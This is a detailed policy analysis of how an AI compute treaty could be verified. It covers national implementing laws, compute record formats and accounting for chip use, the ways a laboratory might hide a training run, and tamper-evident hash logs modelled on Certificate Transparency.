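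But the rule concerns who is using the chips, and a warning regime also needs records of what they are doing. It doesn't cover data centers inside the United States. The Bureau also exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media, although the same chips could train other models. Firms may also try to stay below the threshold. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators with several sites consider whether to separate the computing that serves restricted customers from the rest. And China is unlikely to regard a rule aimed at its own companies as a first step towards reciprocity.

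The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau had previously advised that its regulations did not cover supplying computing capacity, and had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. Together with the fate of the Biden order, this uncertainty is a strong reason to put a treaty duty in an act of Congress.

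The European Union has the best-developed rules on counting compute. A developer whose model meets the 10^25 presumption must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting it, or of learning that it will. Since developers plan compute in advance, some notices should arrive before training ends. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines let a developer calculate the operations from its use of chips or estimate them from the size of the model and its training data. The estimate may be off by up to 30%. That margin is reasonable for deciding which models need extra safety checks, but rivals would want a smaller one near a treaty threshold. Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026) reports that the first major amendment to the AI Act had taken effect by August. The Commission's original proposal for that amendment did not change the 10^25 presumption.

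The main gap in the EU AI Act is that its duties apply only when a company puts a model on the market. The Act does not cover military or national-security systems, or models that a company develops purely for research, and a government planning a surprise would be using one of these.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It does not require them to announce training runs or log chip use, and it places no duty on the company that owns the cluster. China's measures are even further from regulating compute. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. Officials can ask about the source and size of the training data, but the measures set no compute threshold and exempt models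 that are not offered to the public in China. Officials in both countries are used to receiving filings from AI companies, but those filings concern products.

### Legal obstacles and possible answers

In the United States, the Fourth Amendment limits searches of business premises. The Supreme Court decided in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner objects. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to police on demand, because the hotels had no chance to contest the demand before a neutral decision-maker. A law that let officials demand a cloud provider's logs on the spot would have the same flaw. For visits, Congress could follow the chemical weapons act, under which the government first seeks the owner's consent, then a warrant if the owner refuses. That procedure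 is less suited to monitoring equipment that stays on site for years, because each warrant must state when the inspection will begin and end. Congress would have to authorise such equipment separately and provide some way to challenge it in court. The U.S. Code also bars the government from making companies waive constitutional rights under the chemical weapons act in return for a federal contract. If Congress copied that clause, the government could not use contracts to avoid these constitutional limits.

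Compensation for lost trade secrets would work less well in AI than in chemicals. A training method can lose most of its value after six months, and a rival may discover it independently. The company would have to make a plausible case that an inspector took it, and under the act it must normally give the government a year's notice before suing. It would be better to collect less information in the first place by copying the act's rule that limits reports to the minimum necessary.

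Data protection looks easier. Counts of chips and hours don't identify people, so the law can avoid most of the difficulty by keeping users' questions and training data out of the records. Customer names are harder. The US Stored Communications Act restricts what cloud providers may volunteer to the government about their customers, and China's Data Security Law forbids anyone to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. An implementing law can authorise disclosure in both cases if it does so expressly.

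Secrecy laws are a harder problem. A Chinese engineer who gave cluster records to a foreign inspector could be charged under the state secrets or counter-espionage laws, and an American contractor could be charged for revealing a classified workload. Each country would need to protect people who make disclosures required by the treaty. Even then, governments will want a way to keep inspectors out of some buildings. The 1998 act lets the President refuse any inspection that may threaten national security, although the convention gives states no such right. If both countries copied that provision, either could keep inspectors out of the site that its rival was worried about. A law could at least require the government to report any refusal at once, so that the other country could judge what it meant.

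American export law already has a workable test for subsidiaries abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that a firm with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needs the same licence wherever the firm is located. A law implementing the treaty could trace ownership the same way, although a host country could still forbid a subsidiary from handing over its records.

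Conditions of sale can also apply to some chips inside China. A January 2026 US rule requires Chinese importers of certain advanced chips to vet their customers, including remote users, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). Such conditions work only as long as Chinese companies want American chips.

All these answers assume that each government wants its companies to comply. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that China's government does not, and that it favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat. The institute expects that American companies would more or less obey the rules, because courts would enforce them, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. The claim about intent is hard to test, and China has accepted hundreds of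 chemical weapons inspections, some of them at sites where Japan abandoned munitions. But the argument about courts holds whatever China intends, because a national law cannot restrain a government that controls the national authority, the judges and the companies. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme after ratifying the treaty that banned it, partly through Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation.

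National law can only make it more cumbersome for a government to hide a training run. If a named manager must sign each company's records, the government has to involve more people and keep their stories consistent. To detect a hidden run, the verification body would need evidence that the government does not control, such as satellite images and foreign chipmakers' sales records. China's domestic chip production makes those sales records less useful each year. American officials could cheat too, so Beijing would also want outside evidence about Pentagon clusters.

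### An illustrative national law

No government has proposed a law of this kind. *If Anyone Builds It* offers its treaty text only as an example, and its drafters say they are not well versed in international law. The clauses below likewise illustrate, in plain words, what each country would have to enact.

1. *Record keepers.* Anyone who operates a cluster above the treaty's size limit, rents one out or trains a model on one must keep records. This includes public bodies and the armed forces. Companies with their headquarters here have the same duty for clusters that they or their subsidiaries use abroad.
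2. *Records and declarations.* Record keepers must record chip use in the form that the treaty sets and keep the records for five years. They must declare any run above the treaty threshold before it starts, and any significant change of plan before they act on it. A senior manager must sign each declaration.
3. *National authority.* The authority writes the detailed rules, keeps a register of covered chips and checks the records. It may ask only for what the treaty requires.
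4. *Entry.* Inspectors first ask for consent. If the owner refuses, a court must promptly allow a routine inspection that follows the agreed procedure, and may allow others where there is evidence of a violation. If the government blocks an inspection on security grounds, it must tell the verification body within 24 hours.
5. *Sharing and secrecy.* The authority passes the required data to the verification body, whatever other laws say about confidentiality. Anyone who leaks the data commits a crime, and the state compensates companies for their losses. Nobody may punish a person for a disclosure that this law requires.
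6. *Penalties.* The maximum fine for hiding a run is twice what the run cost. Managers who knowingly falsify records can go to prison. If records are missing, the authority treats the chips as having run at full capacity on undeclared training until the record keeper shows otherwise.

The clauses refer to the treaty's limits instead of repeating the numbers, so that the two governments could agree to change a limit without a new vote in Congress. The last sentence of clause 6 is harsh on an honest operator whose storage fails, so the rules would need to allow for backups and prompt reports of accidents. To avoid another 32-month wait for regulations, the two governments could agree that the treaty will not enter into force until both have passed their laws and published the detailed rules.

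## What would the records have to contain?

A verification body would have to know which covered chips exist, who used them and when, what kind of work they did, and how much compute each training run has used so far. Daley's rough list of what a monitor might want to see covers chip inventories, the connections between chips, how busy the chips are, network traffic and the training workload itself. These records have no agreed format. In June 2026 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper written partly to find out where researchers agree on objectives, threats and technical methods.

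The format below is assembled from what several published proposals would need in order to work.

| Record | Main fields | Main keeper | Sent to the verification body | Held for inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Chip identity and type, owner, place, transfers, retirement | Cluster operator | All fields, whenever one changes | Purchase and shipping papers |
| Allocation | Chips, customer, start and end times, links between chips | Cloud provider, or the operator if it rents nothing out | Chip-hours and size of each linked group, under a customer code | Customer names, contracts, wiring plans |
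| Workload | Training, inference or other; run identifier; number format; utilisation | Laboratory | Totals for each period | Code, settings, data, saved weights |
| Running total | Operations so far, operations inherited from earlier runs, declared size | Laboratory | All fields | The calculation behind the total |
| Events | Outages, repairs, gaps in logging | Cluster operator | Gaps in logging and large outages | Repair logs |

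Researchers have written more about what to keep than about what to hand over. In the last two columns, a record keeper sends what the verification body needs for its calculations and holds what would matter only in a dispute. Some technical designs already divide records roughly this way. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, compare locally stored logs to an aircraft's black box, which investigators open only after an incident. They also suggest giving regulators the logs after a delay, when the laboratory methods they reveal are less new.

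### Chips and customers

The records would need an accurate inventory of chips, because every later calculation starts from the number of chips. Shavit proposes an international directory that links each chip's identity number to its owner. Factories, packagers and shippers would each be responsible for the chips they held, and the last holder would have to account for any that went missing. Owners would report resales and damage. If an owner reported losing a large number of chips in, say, a fire that left nothing recognisable, the directory's keepers could investigate whether the fire was a cover story.

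The recorded location has to be exact enough for an inspector to find a particular chip, which in practice means the building, hall and rack. The entry also needs the chip's top speed in each number format. A chipmaker could help its own government by understating that speed, so Baker and colleagues suggest comparing chips with known reference chips instead of relying on the manufacturer. A chip that an operator has written off may still work in another hall, so it would be safer to leave its entry open until someone independent has seen the chip destroyed.

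Allocation records show who had use of the chips, and they can clear most customers without any information about their work. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) introduced this reasoning as "compute accounting". No single job can have used more compute than the customer used in total. Suppose a company rents 1,000 H100s for 90 days. Even at full speed, they could perform only 7.8×10^24 operations, so the records alone are enough to rule out a completed run of 10^25 operations on those chips.

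This works less well if the customers are cooperating. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) points out that a single actor could split a large run into many innocent-looking jobs. Cloud companies can check their customers' identities, but that is little help when a government is behind all of them. Companies with a common owner should at least share a customer code, so that the verification body can add up their chips. Where they have no common owner, it would have to add up the unexplained compute of the whole country.

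The record of how chips were linked can also rule out their use in a large training run, because such a run needs heavy traffic among its chips. Scher and Thiergart describe arranging chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. Such a group could still send text to users, but it could not usefully join a large run. The operator would only have to record the arrangement and let inspectors confirm it. But researchers keep finding ways to train over slower connections, so the limits on outside connection speed would have to tighten.

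### What the chips were doing

The workload record begins with a category, and the options must include more than "training" and "inference". Scientists also use AI chips for climate models and other simulations, and Shavit found no straightforward way to tell from the chip whether it is training a neural network or doing something else. An operator could therefore hide a training run by labeling it "other", so anyone who uses that label should have to describe the work and keep the code. Baker and colleagues add that some of this non-AI work could move to ordinary processors, which would remove it from the records.

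Utilisation, the share of a chip's top speed that a job achieves, is the hardest field to get right. Baker and colleagues put the range at below 1% to around 90%, depending on the type of work, the hardware and the software, and note that training commonly reaches about 50%. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) reports a lower average of 25.1% across 608 training jobs that a research group ran on H100s in August and September 2025, using between 8 and 5,888 chips each. The 40% used in the calculations so far is a reasonable middle value for a large run, but it could be well off for any particular job.

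That study also compared two measures of utilisation, one based on the operation count reported by the training software and the other on chip readings taken every 30 seconds. The averages were 25.1% and 25.0%, but for individual jobs the two measures differed by 6.2 percentage points on average, and for one group of jobs with an unusual model design they differed by 18 points. For jobs on at least 768 chips, the difference was consistently less than five points. This is encouraging for a treaty, because a laboratory could keep the software's count, the cluster operator could keep the chip readings, and the verification body could compare them. But on 60,000 chips over 25 days, an error of five percentage points amounts to 6.5×10^24 operations, about two-thirds of a training run of 10^25 operations.

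Events need their own record because large clusters break down often. When Meta trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 H100s, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. An accurate log of such a run would contain many stops, restarts and replaced parts, and a dishonest operator could hide a lot of work among them. Each entry should give the chips affected, the times and the cause. A gap in the logging is more suspicious than a breakdown because the unlogged chips may still be working. The illustrative law's presumption about missing records would give operators a strong reason to report such gaps quickly.

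### Evidence that the work was real

All these fields are only claims. A laboratory could record 50,000 chips as running inference when they were training a new model, and the totals would still add up.

Shavit proposes tying the claims to what was in the chips' memory. At random moments, software built into a chip would briefly pause the chip's work and copy the part of the model's weights that the chip was holding. The operator would store this copy, called a weight snapshot. The chip would save a hash of the copy, a short fingerprint that changes if the copy changes, where an inspector could later find it. The timing must be random because an operator who knew it in advance could swap in harmless weights first. Shavit's calculations assume that each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, so 100,000 chips would produce about 10,000 a day.

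A snapshot tells an inspector very little by itself. It is a list of millions or billions of numbers from one slice of a model, and doesn't even reveal how large the whole model is. But those exact numbers are very unlikely to come from anything except the training run that produced them. Shavit would therefore make the laboratory keep a training transcript, which has three parts:

- the settings of the run, including the seed, a number from which the software generates the random starting weights;
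- the training data, in the order in which the model received them;
- checkpoints, which are complete copies of the weights saved at intervals.

For each snapshot, the laboratory has to produce a transcript of the training that led to it. The transcript shows how far the run had progressed and therefore how much compute it had used. To protect its secrets, the laboratory would first hand over only hashes of the transcript and later open the contents on a computer that both sides trust.

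Keeping these records would be burdensome, because a checkpoint can take up terabytes and the laboratory would need transcripts for every run that inspectors might sample. That includes small runs, since a lone slice of weights from a small run looks much like one from a large run. The method is also unproven. Shavit thinks it plausible that a laboratory could not construct a false transcript ending in the right weights, but leaves a reliable test for false transcripts as an open problem. One useful precaution is for the laboratory to commit to its settings and data by logging a hash of them before training starts, when it cannot know what the snapshots will contain and so cannot design a false history to match them. This doesn't extend easily to reinforcement learning, in which the model generates much of its training data during training.

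In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that data centers could set up a registry of training transcripts in less than a year, but that on-chip logging would take one to five years to develop. A treaty could start with the registry, but until the chips could log snapshots, they would hold no evidence to expose a false transcript.

### Details needed to repeat a calculation

A checker can test a transcript by repeating a small part of the work and comparing the results, if the records contain enough detail to reproduce the answer. This is difficult because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them affects the result. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, it gets 100 after each step. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 101. A large model involves an enormous number of such sums,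 spread over many chips.

Baker and colleagues list factors that could make two honest runs of the same calculation give different results, and the records would need fields for most of them. The record keeper would have to save every random seed, the number format, the rounding method, the chip type, and the software versions. It would also have to save whole batches, the groups of inputs that the chips processed together. In some models, the path that one user's question takes depends on the other questions in the batch, so nobody can reproduce the answer from the question alone.

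Without these details, checking would take more computation or be impossible. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) estimates that imitating the original order of the additions would make a check take at least ten times as much computation. A checker with the same type of chip and the same software might avoid much of that extra computation.

Storing these records for inference raises a privacy concern because they would include users' questions. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping the questions for only a few days when nothing looks wrong, or keeping a random sample. They calculate that storage would add only about 0.01% to the cost of running the model.

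Other designs rely less on the laboratory's account of what happened inside. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose putting devices on every cable between a data center and the outside world to hash and time-stamp the data passing through. The operator would store the data for as long as the agreement required and produce them if the other side challenged a hash. Because the traffic record is separate from any later replay or judgement about compliance, both sides could agree on what evidence to collect before they agreed on how to analyse it. The system is designed to make it hard to smuggle out the results of a hidden run, which is less useful for a warning regime than for a ban, because a government could finish the run and use the model inside the building.

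How much evidence is enough depends on the treaty. The LessWrong discussion *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute* explains the appeal of evidence that identifies every forward pass (each time a model processes an input), which could in principle serve any rule. A reader replied that a near-term system only needs to produce enough signal to raise a warning. The reader's standard fits better for a treaty that only requires notice of large runs. The verification body needs to know that a run is large and whose it is, but it doesn't need to know most of what the model is learning.

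### A month's accounts for 100,000 chips

Compute accounting, as Baker and colleagues use the term, means comparing what a set of chips could have done with the work declared for them. Take the earlier example of a cluster with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second. In 30 days it could perform about 2.6×10^26 operations at full speed, or about 1.0×10^26 at 40% utilisation, and it has 72 million chip-hours to explain, a chip-hour being one chip for one hour. Suppose the records look like this:

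| Use | Chips and time | Chip-hours | Utilisation | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One declared training run | 60,000 for 25 days | 36.0 million | 40% | 5.2×10^25 |
| Inference for customers | 30,000 for 30 days | 21.6 million | 15% | 1.2×10^25 |
| Small experiments | 5,000 for 30 days | 3.6 million | 25% | 3.2×10^24 |
| Idle between runs | 60,000 for 5 days | 7.2 million | 0 | 0 |
| No record | 5,000 for 30 days | 3.6 million | unknown | 5.2×10^24 if 40% |

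The operator has explained 95% of the chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, the other 5,000 chips could have performed about half of a 10^25 FLOP run. If the same chips are missing from the records next month, the unexplained total passes 10^25 FLOP, so the verification body has to add up the gaps across months.

A percentage is also a poor way to set the permitted gap. On a site with a million such chips, a 5% gap would allow 5.2×10^25 unexplained operations in a single month. A better limit would be a fixed amount of compute, well below the run threshold, for all of a country's covered clusters together.

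Chip-hours are the better unit for the cluster's overall balance, and operations for the size of each run. Measured in operations, the declared work comes to 6.7×10^25, but the cluster could have done 1.0×10^26 at 40% utilization, so 3.7×10^25 appears to be missing. More than half of that gap arises because inference ran at 15%, which can easily happen because chips that are generating text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory.

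However, the chip-hours can balance even when a label is false, so the balance is only as reliable as the evidence for each line. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer who claims to use 80% of a data center for inference and 20% for training, but is using all of it for one large training run. In the table, the 30,000 chips listed under inference could have performed 3.1×10^25 operations of training at 40% utilisation.

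A laboratory that wants to hide a training run has to overstate its innocent work, so that no chip-hours are left unaccounted for. Baker and colleagues describe several ways to do this. The laboratory might claim to have run the same job more often than it did, submit code full of calculations that it never carried out, or choose an inference job whose answers it could predict with little computation. A hash of each job's inputs would help to expose exact repeats, but padded code is harder to catch.

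### Why honest accounts may not balance

Baker and colleagues offer three ways to decide how many chip-hours a declared job explains. The simplest divides the declared operations by what one chip could do in an hour if the software were highly efficient:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (top speed per hour × best achievable utilisation)

In the second method, checkers use power use and similar measurements to estimate how many operations the chips executed, then compare the estimate with the declared number. In the third, they compare the chips' pattern of power use and data traffic with the pattern the declared job should produce.

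If the best achievable utilisation is 50%, the simple formula gives 5.2×10^25 ÷ (3.6×10^18 × 0.5), or about 29 million chip-hours, for the training run in the table. The run actually took 36 million because the laboratory's software reached only 40%. An honest laboratory therefore seems to have 7 million chip-hours to spare, enough for a secret run of 1.3×10^25. If the verification body assumed 40% instead, this laboratory's account would balance, but a more skilful one could reach 50% and use the spare chip-hours secretly. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the best utilisation realistically, and even helping companies to reach it, although rivals may be reluctant to improve each other's training software.

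Recomputation causes a second mismatch. During training, a model processes the data in a forward pass, and the chips then work backwards through the model to calculate how each weight should change. This backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, but storing them all takes up scarce memory, so chips often discard some and calculate them again. Scher and Thiergart describe an operator who declares a training run of 10^25 operations when the chips executed 1.5×10^25. Both figures are correct, because the declared figure leaves out the repeated work.

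Training the most common type of language model takes about six operations per weight for each token (a short piece of text), two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Repeating the entire forward pass once adds two more operations, or a third. An extra half is therefore on the high side, and a laboratory that reported it should have to explain why.

A treaty has to choose which estimate of compute counts towards the threshold. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, in its *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, describes the same two methods of estimating compute as the EU guidelines. An estimate based on chip use can include recomputation, while one based on model size normally leaves it out, so a run estimated at 8×10^24 from model size might come to 1.2×10^25 from chip use. The estimate from model size is better for a threshold,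 because repeating calculations does not improve the model. The records still need both numbers, because chips can't do other work while they are recomputing.

A laboratory that recorded both could still lie about how much it recomputed. If the laboratory in the table claimed Scher and Thiergart's ratio, it would report 7.8×10^25 executed operations, of which 2.6×10^25 were recomputation. If it had not recomputed anything, it could have spent those 2.6×10^25 operations on a secret run. Baker and colleagues propose a cap on the ratio of executed to declared operations. A cap of four-thirds, which allows one full repeat of the forward pass, would reduce the number of operations the laboratory could hide to 1.7×10^25. Forbidding recomputation would eliminate this loophole but substantially reduce efficiency.

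So on a cluster of this size, a month's accounts could give reasonable assurance that nobody hid a run of 10^26 operations. The same assurance for 10^25 would also require good evidence about individual jobs, which is a difficulty given the case for the lower threshold.

### Adding up a run that someone has split

Daley treats a training run spread over several firms or countries as a problem of accounting and attribution. Suppose one company trains a model for 6×10^24 operations and passes the weights to a second company, which adds 5×10^24. Each company has stayed below 10^25 operations, but the model's total is 1.1×10^25.

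A shared run identifier would solve this problem if the companies report honestly. The verification body issues the identifier when a laboratory first registers a run, and everyone who works on that model includes it in their records, regardless of firm, site or month. A laboratory that starts from existing weights also enters the earlier run's identifier and total. The second company in the example would start its running total at 6×10^24 and would have to declare the run before adding the rest. Both companies would need to register runs well below the threshold, or there would be no earlier total to enter.

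Shavit considers a dishonest laboratory that reports one long training run as several short ones, leaving out that each started from the weights the last one produced. The remedy is to require every new run to start from random weights that a known program generates from a short seed. A checker can run the program with the same seed and see whether the starting weights match. Weights that have already been trained for months will not match, and the laboratory then has to say where they came from.

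Adding up the contributions can count the same operations twice, as Petrie and Aarne illustrate with two chips. The first performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to the second, which performs 1,000 more and sends the result back marked "3,000". If the first chip adds that to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two have done only 3,000 between them. Keeping a separate entry for each source, and updating it only when a higher number for that source arrives, prevents this. Petrie and Aarne propose that a secure processor beside each AI chip do this automatically and attach the list of entries to all outgoing data. For a million chips, the list would take up about 30 megabytes, which is little compared with the data they already exchange. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes the result as a chain of receipts that an auditor can follow back to the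 random starting weights.

Companies would need the same rule. If a base model took 8×10^24 operations and two teams each use another 3×10^24 to develop a new version of it, each version has a running total of 1.1×10^25, so both need declaring. Adding the two totals gives 2.2×10^25, but the chips did only 1.4×10^25 operations. The records therefore need a separate field for inherited operations, which count towards the size of a run but must be left out of the cluster's monthly balance.

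A laboratory could also hide earlier computation by carrying the results of one run into another as part of the "training data", so that the second run looked new. To guard against this, Petrie and Aarne would have operators log a hash of data that enter the system and later show where the data came from. The alternative is a forced delay between runs. If each run had to stop at 10^26 operations and its results could not enter another for three months, reaching 10^27 in stages would take at least 30 months. Such a delay suits a cap on compute, but a warning regime allows runs of any size, so it would have little reason to slow honest work and could rely on operators' explanations of where their data came from.

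### Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and abandoned runs

Even accurate records would leave some cases ambiguous, such as fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model a little further for a particular purpose. If the operations used to train the original model always count, anyone who spends an afternoon fine-tuning a model trained with 10^26 operations would have to declare a run above the threshold, and the important notices would be hard to find among thousands of trivial ones.

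European law has two different rules for models derived from other models. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not?*, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model comes under the rules for such models only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. In a warning treaty, that rule would let a company take a model trained with 9×10^24 operations, add 2.9×10^24 and declare nothing. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the original model's compute does carry over to smaller versions made by distillation, which trains a small model on a large one's answers, or by quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely. That makes sense for product safety, but such a version rarely gives a rival government a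 new reason to worry.

A workable compromise might be to record the inherited total every time but require a new declaration only when the work added since the last declaration passes a fixed amount, such as a tenth of the threshold. Counting from the last declaration would stop a laboratory from adding work in many small pieces without ever giving notice.

Reinforcement learning is harder to record because it mixes training and inference. The chips that generate the model's attempts do the same kind of work as chips serving customers, and may be at a different site from the chips that adjust the weights. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the European guidelines count the generation of synthetic data towards training compute. A treaty could likewise require the run identifier in the record of any inference whose output goes into training.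 But a laboratory may decide in June to train on customers' conversations with the model from March, and nobody could have labelled that inference correctly at the time.

Discarded attempts are another difficulty. If the laboratory generates ten attempts at each problem and trains on one, counting only that one would leave out about nine-tenths of the generating work. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that their automatic counter could miss some of this work, because it follows data from chip to chip, and a failed attempt may never be sent anywhere. The laboratory's own workload records are better than the counter for this purpose, as long as the rules require it to include failed attempts.

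Whole runs fail too. A laboratory may train for three weeks, discover a problem, and return to a checkpoint from the first week. The two discarded weeks contributed nothing to the final weights, though the staff may have learned much from them. Their operations count toward the cluster's balance because the chips were busy. It is safer to count them toward the size of the run as well, marked as abandoned and recorded with a hash of the last checkpoint. Leaving them out seems fairer, but would let a laboratory label a successful run as abandoned and keep the weights. A second attempt at the same model should also keep the first one's identifier, or a rival government might mistake three attempts at one model for three new models.

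## How can records be made tamper-evident?

Suppose a laboratory records in its log that 60,000 of its chips spent March 6 answering customers' questions. A rival government would want to know whether the laboratory has since changed the entry, whether the entry was true to begin with, and whether the log leaves anything out. Cryptography can show whether the entry was changed, and doing so takes very little computation. It helps much less with truth and completeness, because it can preserve a false entry as easily as a true one and cannot reveal activity that the laboratory never recorded.

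*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, a 2009 paper by Crosby and Wallach of Rice University, describes a method with the same limit. It ensures that nobody can secretly hide or change an event once it has properly entered the log, but they accept that whoever supplies the events could "insert garbage". They also assume that the log's keeper may be dishonest from the first day. Older methods were designed for an honest keeper whom an attacker later compromises. That assumption would be too generous for a treaty, because the record keeper belongs to the monitored party. Crosby and Wallach think it impractical to stop a dishonest keeper from destroying or altering its own files, so their method aims to ensure that somebody detects it.

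### From an entry to a lodged hash

A hash, the short fingerprint of a record, is 32 bytes long in the widely used SHA-256 method, however long the record is, and nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same one. A record keeper could use this in five steps:

1. It writes an entry, attaches a long random number, and hashes the two together.
2. It combines the hashes of all the entries so far into one top hash.
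3. It signs the top hash with a secret digital key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, so the record keeper cannot later deny having sent the hash.
4. It sends the signed top hash at once to the verification body, which notes the time of arrival.
5. It keeps the entries, the random numbers and the lower hashes on its own computers until an inspector asks for them.

The random number keeps short entries secret. Nobody can run a hash backwards, but without the random number a checker could hash every likely entry and look for a match. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one chip built for the purpose could recover any meaningful passage of fewer than about seven tokens within a month. The same chip could recover a count of chips in a fraction of a second. Attaching a long random number creates far too many possibilities to try.

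The simplest way to combine hashes is a chain, in which each new hash covers the new entry and the previous hash. The latest hash then depends on everything before it, but a checker has to work through much of the chain to confirm that it contains a particular entry. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach estimate that this might take 800 megabytes of data. Their alternative, a tree of hashes, takes 3 kilobytes.

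The verification body has to timestamp each hash when it arrives, because a record keeper that dated its own hashes could backdate them. The timestamp shows only that the entries existed by then, and the record keeper can rewrite them freely until the hash arrives. A laboratory with a very large cluster that sent one hash a month could finish a run of 10^26 operations, wait to see what its rival seemed to know, and then write the month's log. Hourly hashes would reduce the time for rewriting to an hour. A year of hourly hashes is 8,760 hashes, or about 280 kilobytes before signatures.

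Keeping a tamper-evident log would not strain a large cluster. One reading from each of 100,000 chips every 30 seconds makes about 3,300 entries a second. Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events a second on a single processor core, and 10,500 when other hardware did the signing.

### A log of eight records

Suppose the log has eight entries, one for each of the first eight days of March, with hashes A to H. The laboratory hashes A and B together to get AB, C and D to get CD, and so on up the tree until a single top hash remains. The laboratory's original entry for March 6 was "60,000 chips, training". In April it changes "training" to "inference".

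| Level | Hashes in the tree | Changed by the new entry for March 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Single entries | A, B, C, D, E, F, G, H | F |
| Pairs | AB, CD, EF, GH | EF |
| Fours | ABCD, EFGH | EFGH |
| Top | ABCDEFGH | ABCDEFGH |

Only four of the fifteen hashes change, but the top hash is always among them. Certificate Transparency's *Verifiable data structures*, which documents a public system for logging website certificates, describes the same chain of changes in a log of four records. The laboratory could recalculate all four hashes instantly and present a tree with no visible flaw. The verification body can detect the change only because it still holds the top hash from March, which does not match the new one.

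To prove that an entry belongs to the log, the laboratory sends it with its random number and the few hashes needed to rebuild the path to the top. For March 6 these are E, GH and ABCD. The verification body hashes the entry to get F, combines F with E to get EF, then EF with GH to get EFGH, and finally EFGH with ABCD to get the top hash. If the result matches the one it received in March, the entry is the original. If the laboratory sends the altered entry, the result will not match, and the laboratory has no practical way to find other hashes that would make it match.

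Proving that an entry is in a log of eight takes three accompanying hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. For a log of a million entries, the proof takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The verification body learns nothing about what the other entries contain.

The verification body also has to check that each new top hash extends the old log, or a laboratory could invent a fresh log every hour. When the log had four entries, its top hash was ABCD. Once it has eight, the laboratory sends EFGH, the hash of the four new entries, and the verification body combines it with the ABCD it already holds. If the result matches the new top hash, the first four entries are still in the log and unaltered. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, gives a formula by which this check needs at most 21 hashes for a log of a million entries. The IETF's *Key Transparency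 Protocol* (2025), a draft standard for directories of encryption keys, relies on the same two kinds of proof.

Records can stay tamper-evident even if their keeper deletes old entries. Crosby and Wallach extend their tree so that the keeper can delete entries under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted nothing else. A laboratory might then delete users' questions after a few days while keeping its chip records for five years.

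### Lessons from website certificates

A verification body could issue signed, timestamped receipts for top hashes, so that neither side could dispute what had arrived and when. Certificate Transparency uses similar receipts for the certificates that browsers check to confirm that a website is genuine. If a certification authority, the company that issues these certificates, gives one to the wrong person, an impostor can pose as a bank. Under Certificate Transparency, authorities submit their certificates to public logs, and each log returns a signed timestamp as a receipt. If the log's operator cannot later produce the entry, the receipt is evidence against the operator.

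Laurie and colleagues make clear that the logs help people find bad certificates but do not prevent them. A bank knows which certificates it ordered, so it can recognise a false one. Browsers can also refuse any certificate that is missing from the logs, which gives certificate authorities a strong reason to log them all. Compute records have neither advantage, because no outsider knows what a laboratory's entry for a given day should have been, and a secretly trained model works without appearing in a log.

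A treaty could still make some omissions visible by requiring every chip in the inventory to produce a numbered entry each hour, even when idle. The record keeper would then have to explain any missing number. This would not help with a hidden data center, because chips that never entered the inventory would leave no gap in the numbering.

A dishonest log operator could also show different versions of its log to different people, a weakness that Laurie and colleagues leave for others to solve. Under a treaty, the verification body could address this fairly simply by forwarding every top hash to both governments, since the hashes do not reveal the entries. Crosby and Wallach stress that a log is not tamper-evident if nobody examines it, and two rival governments would each have good reason to make sure it is examined.

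### Where truthful entries could come from

Entries could come from the operator's own software, the chips, or separate devices that observe the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use and finds that those a treaty needs most are among the least mature.

| Source of entries | Readiness | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
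| Operator's software | Cloud companies already use it for billing | The operator can enter anything |
| Chip firmware with attestation | Years of development for treaty use | The operator holds the chip, and a rival's company may have made it |
| Devices outside the chips | Power meters exist; treaty-grade network devices are still designs | Each side may suspect the other of doctoring them |

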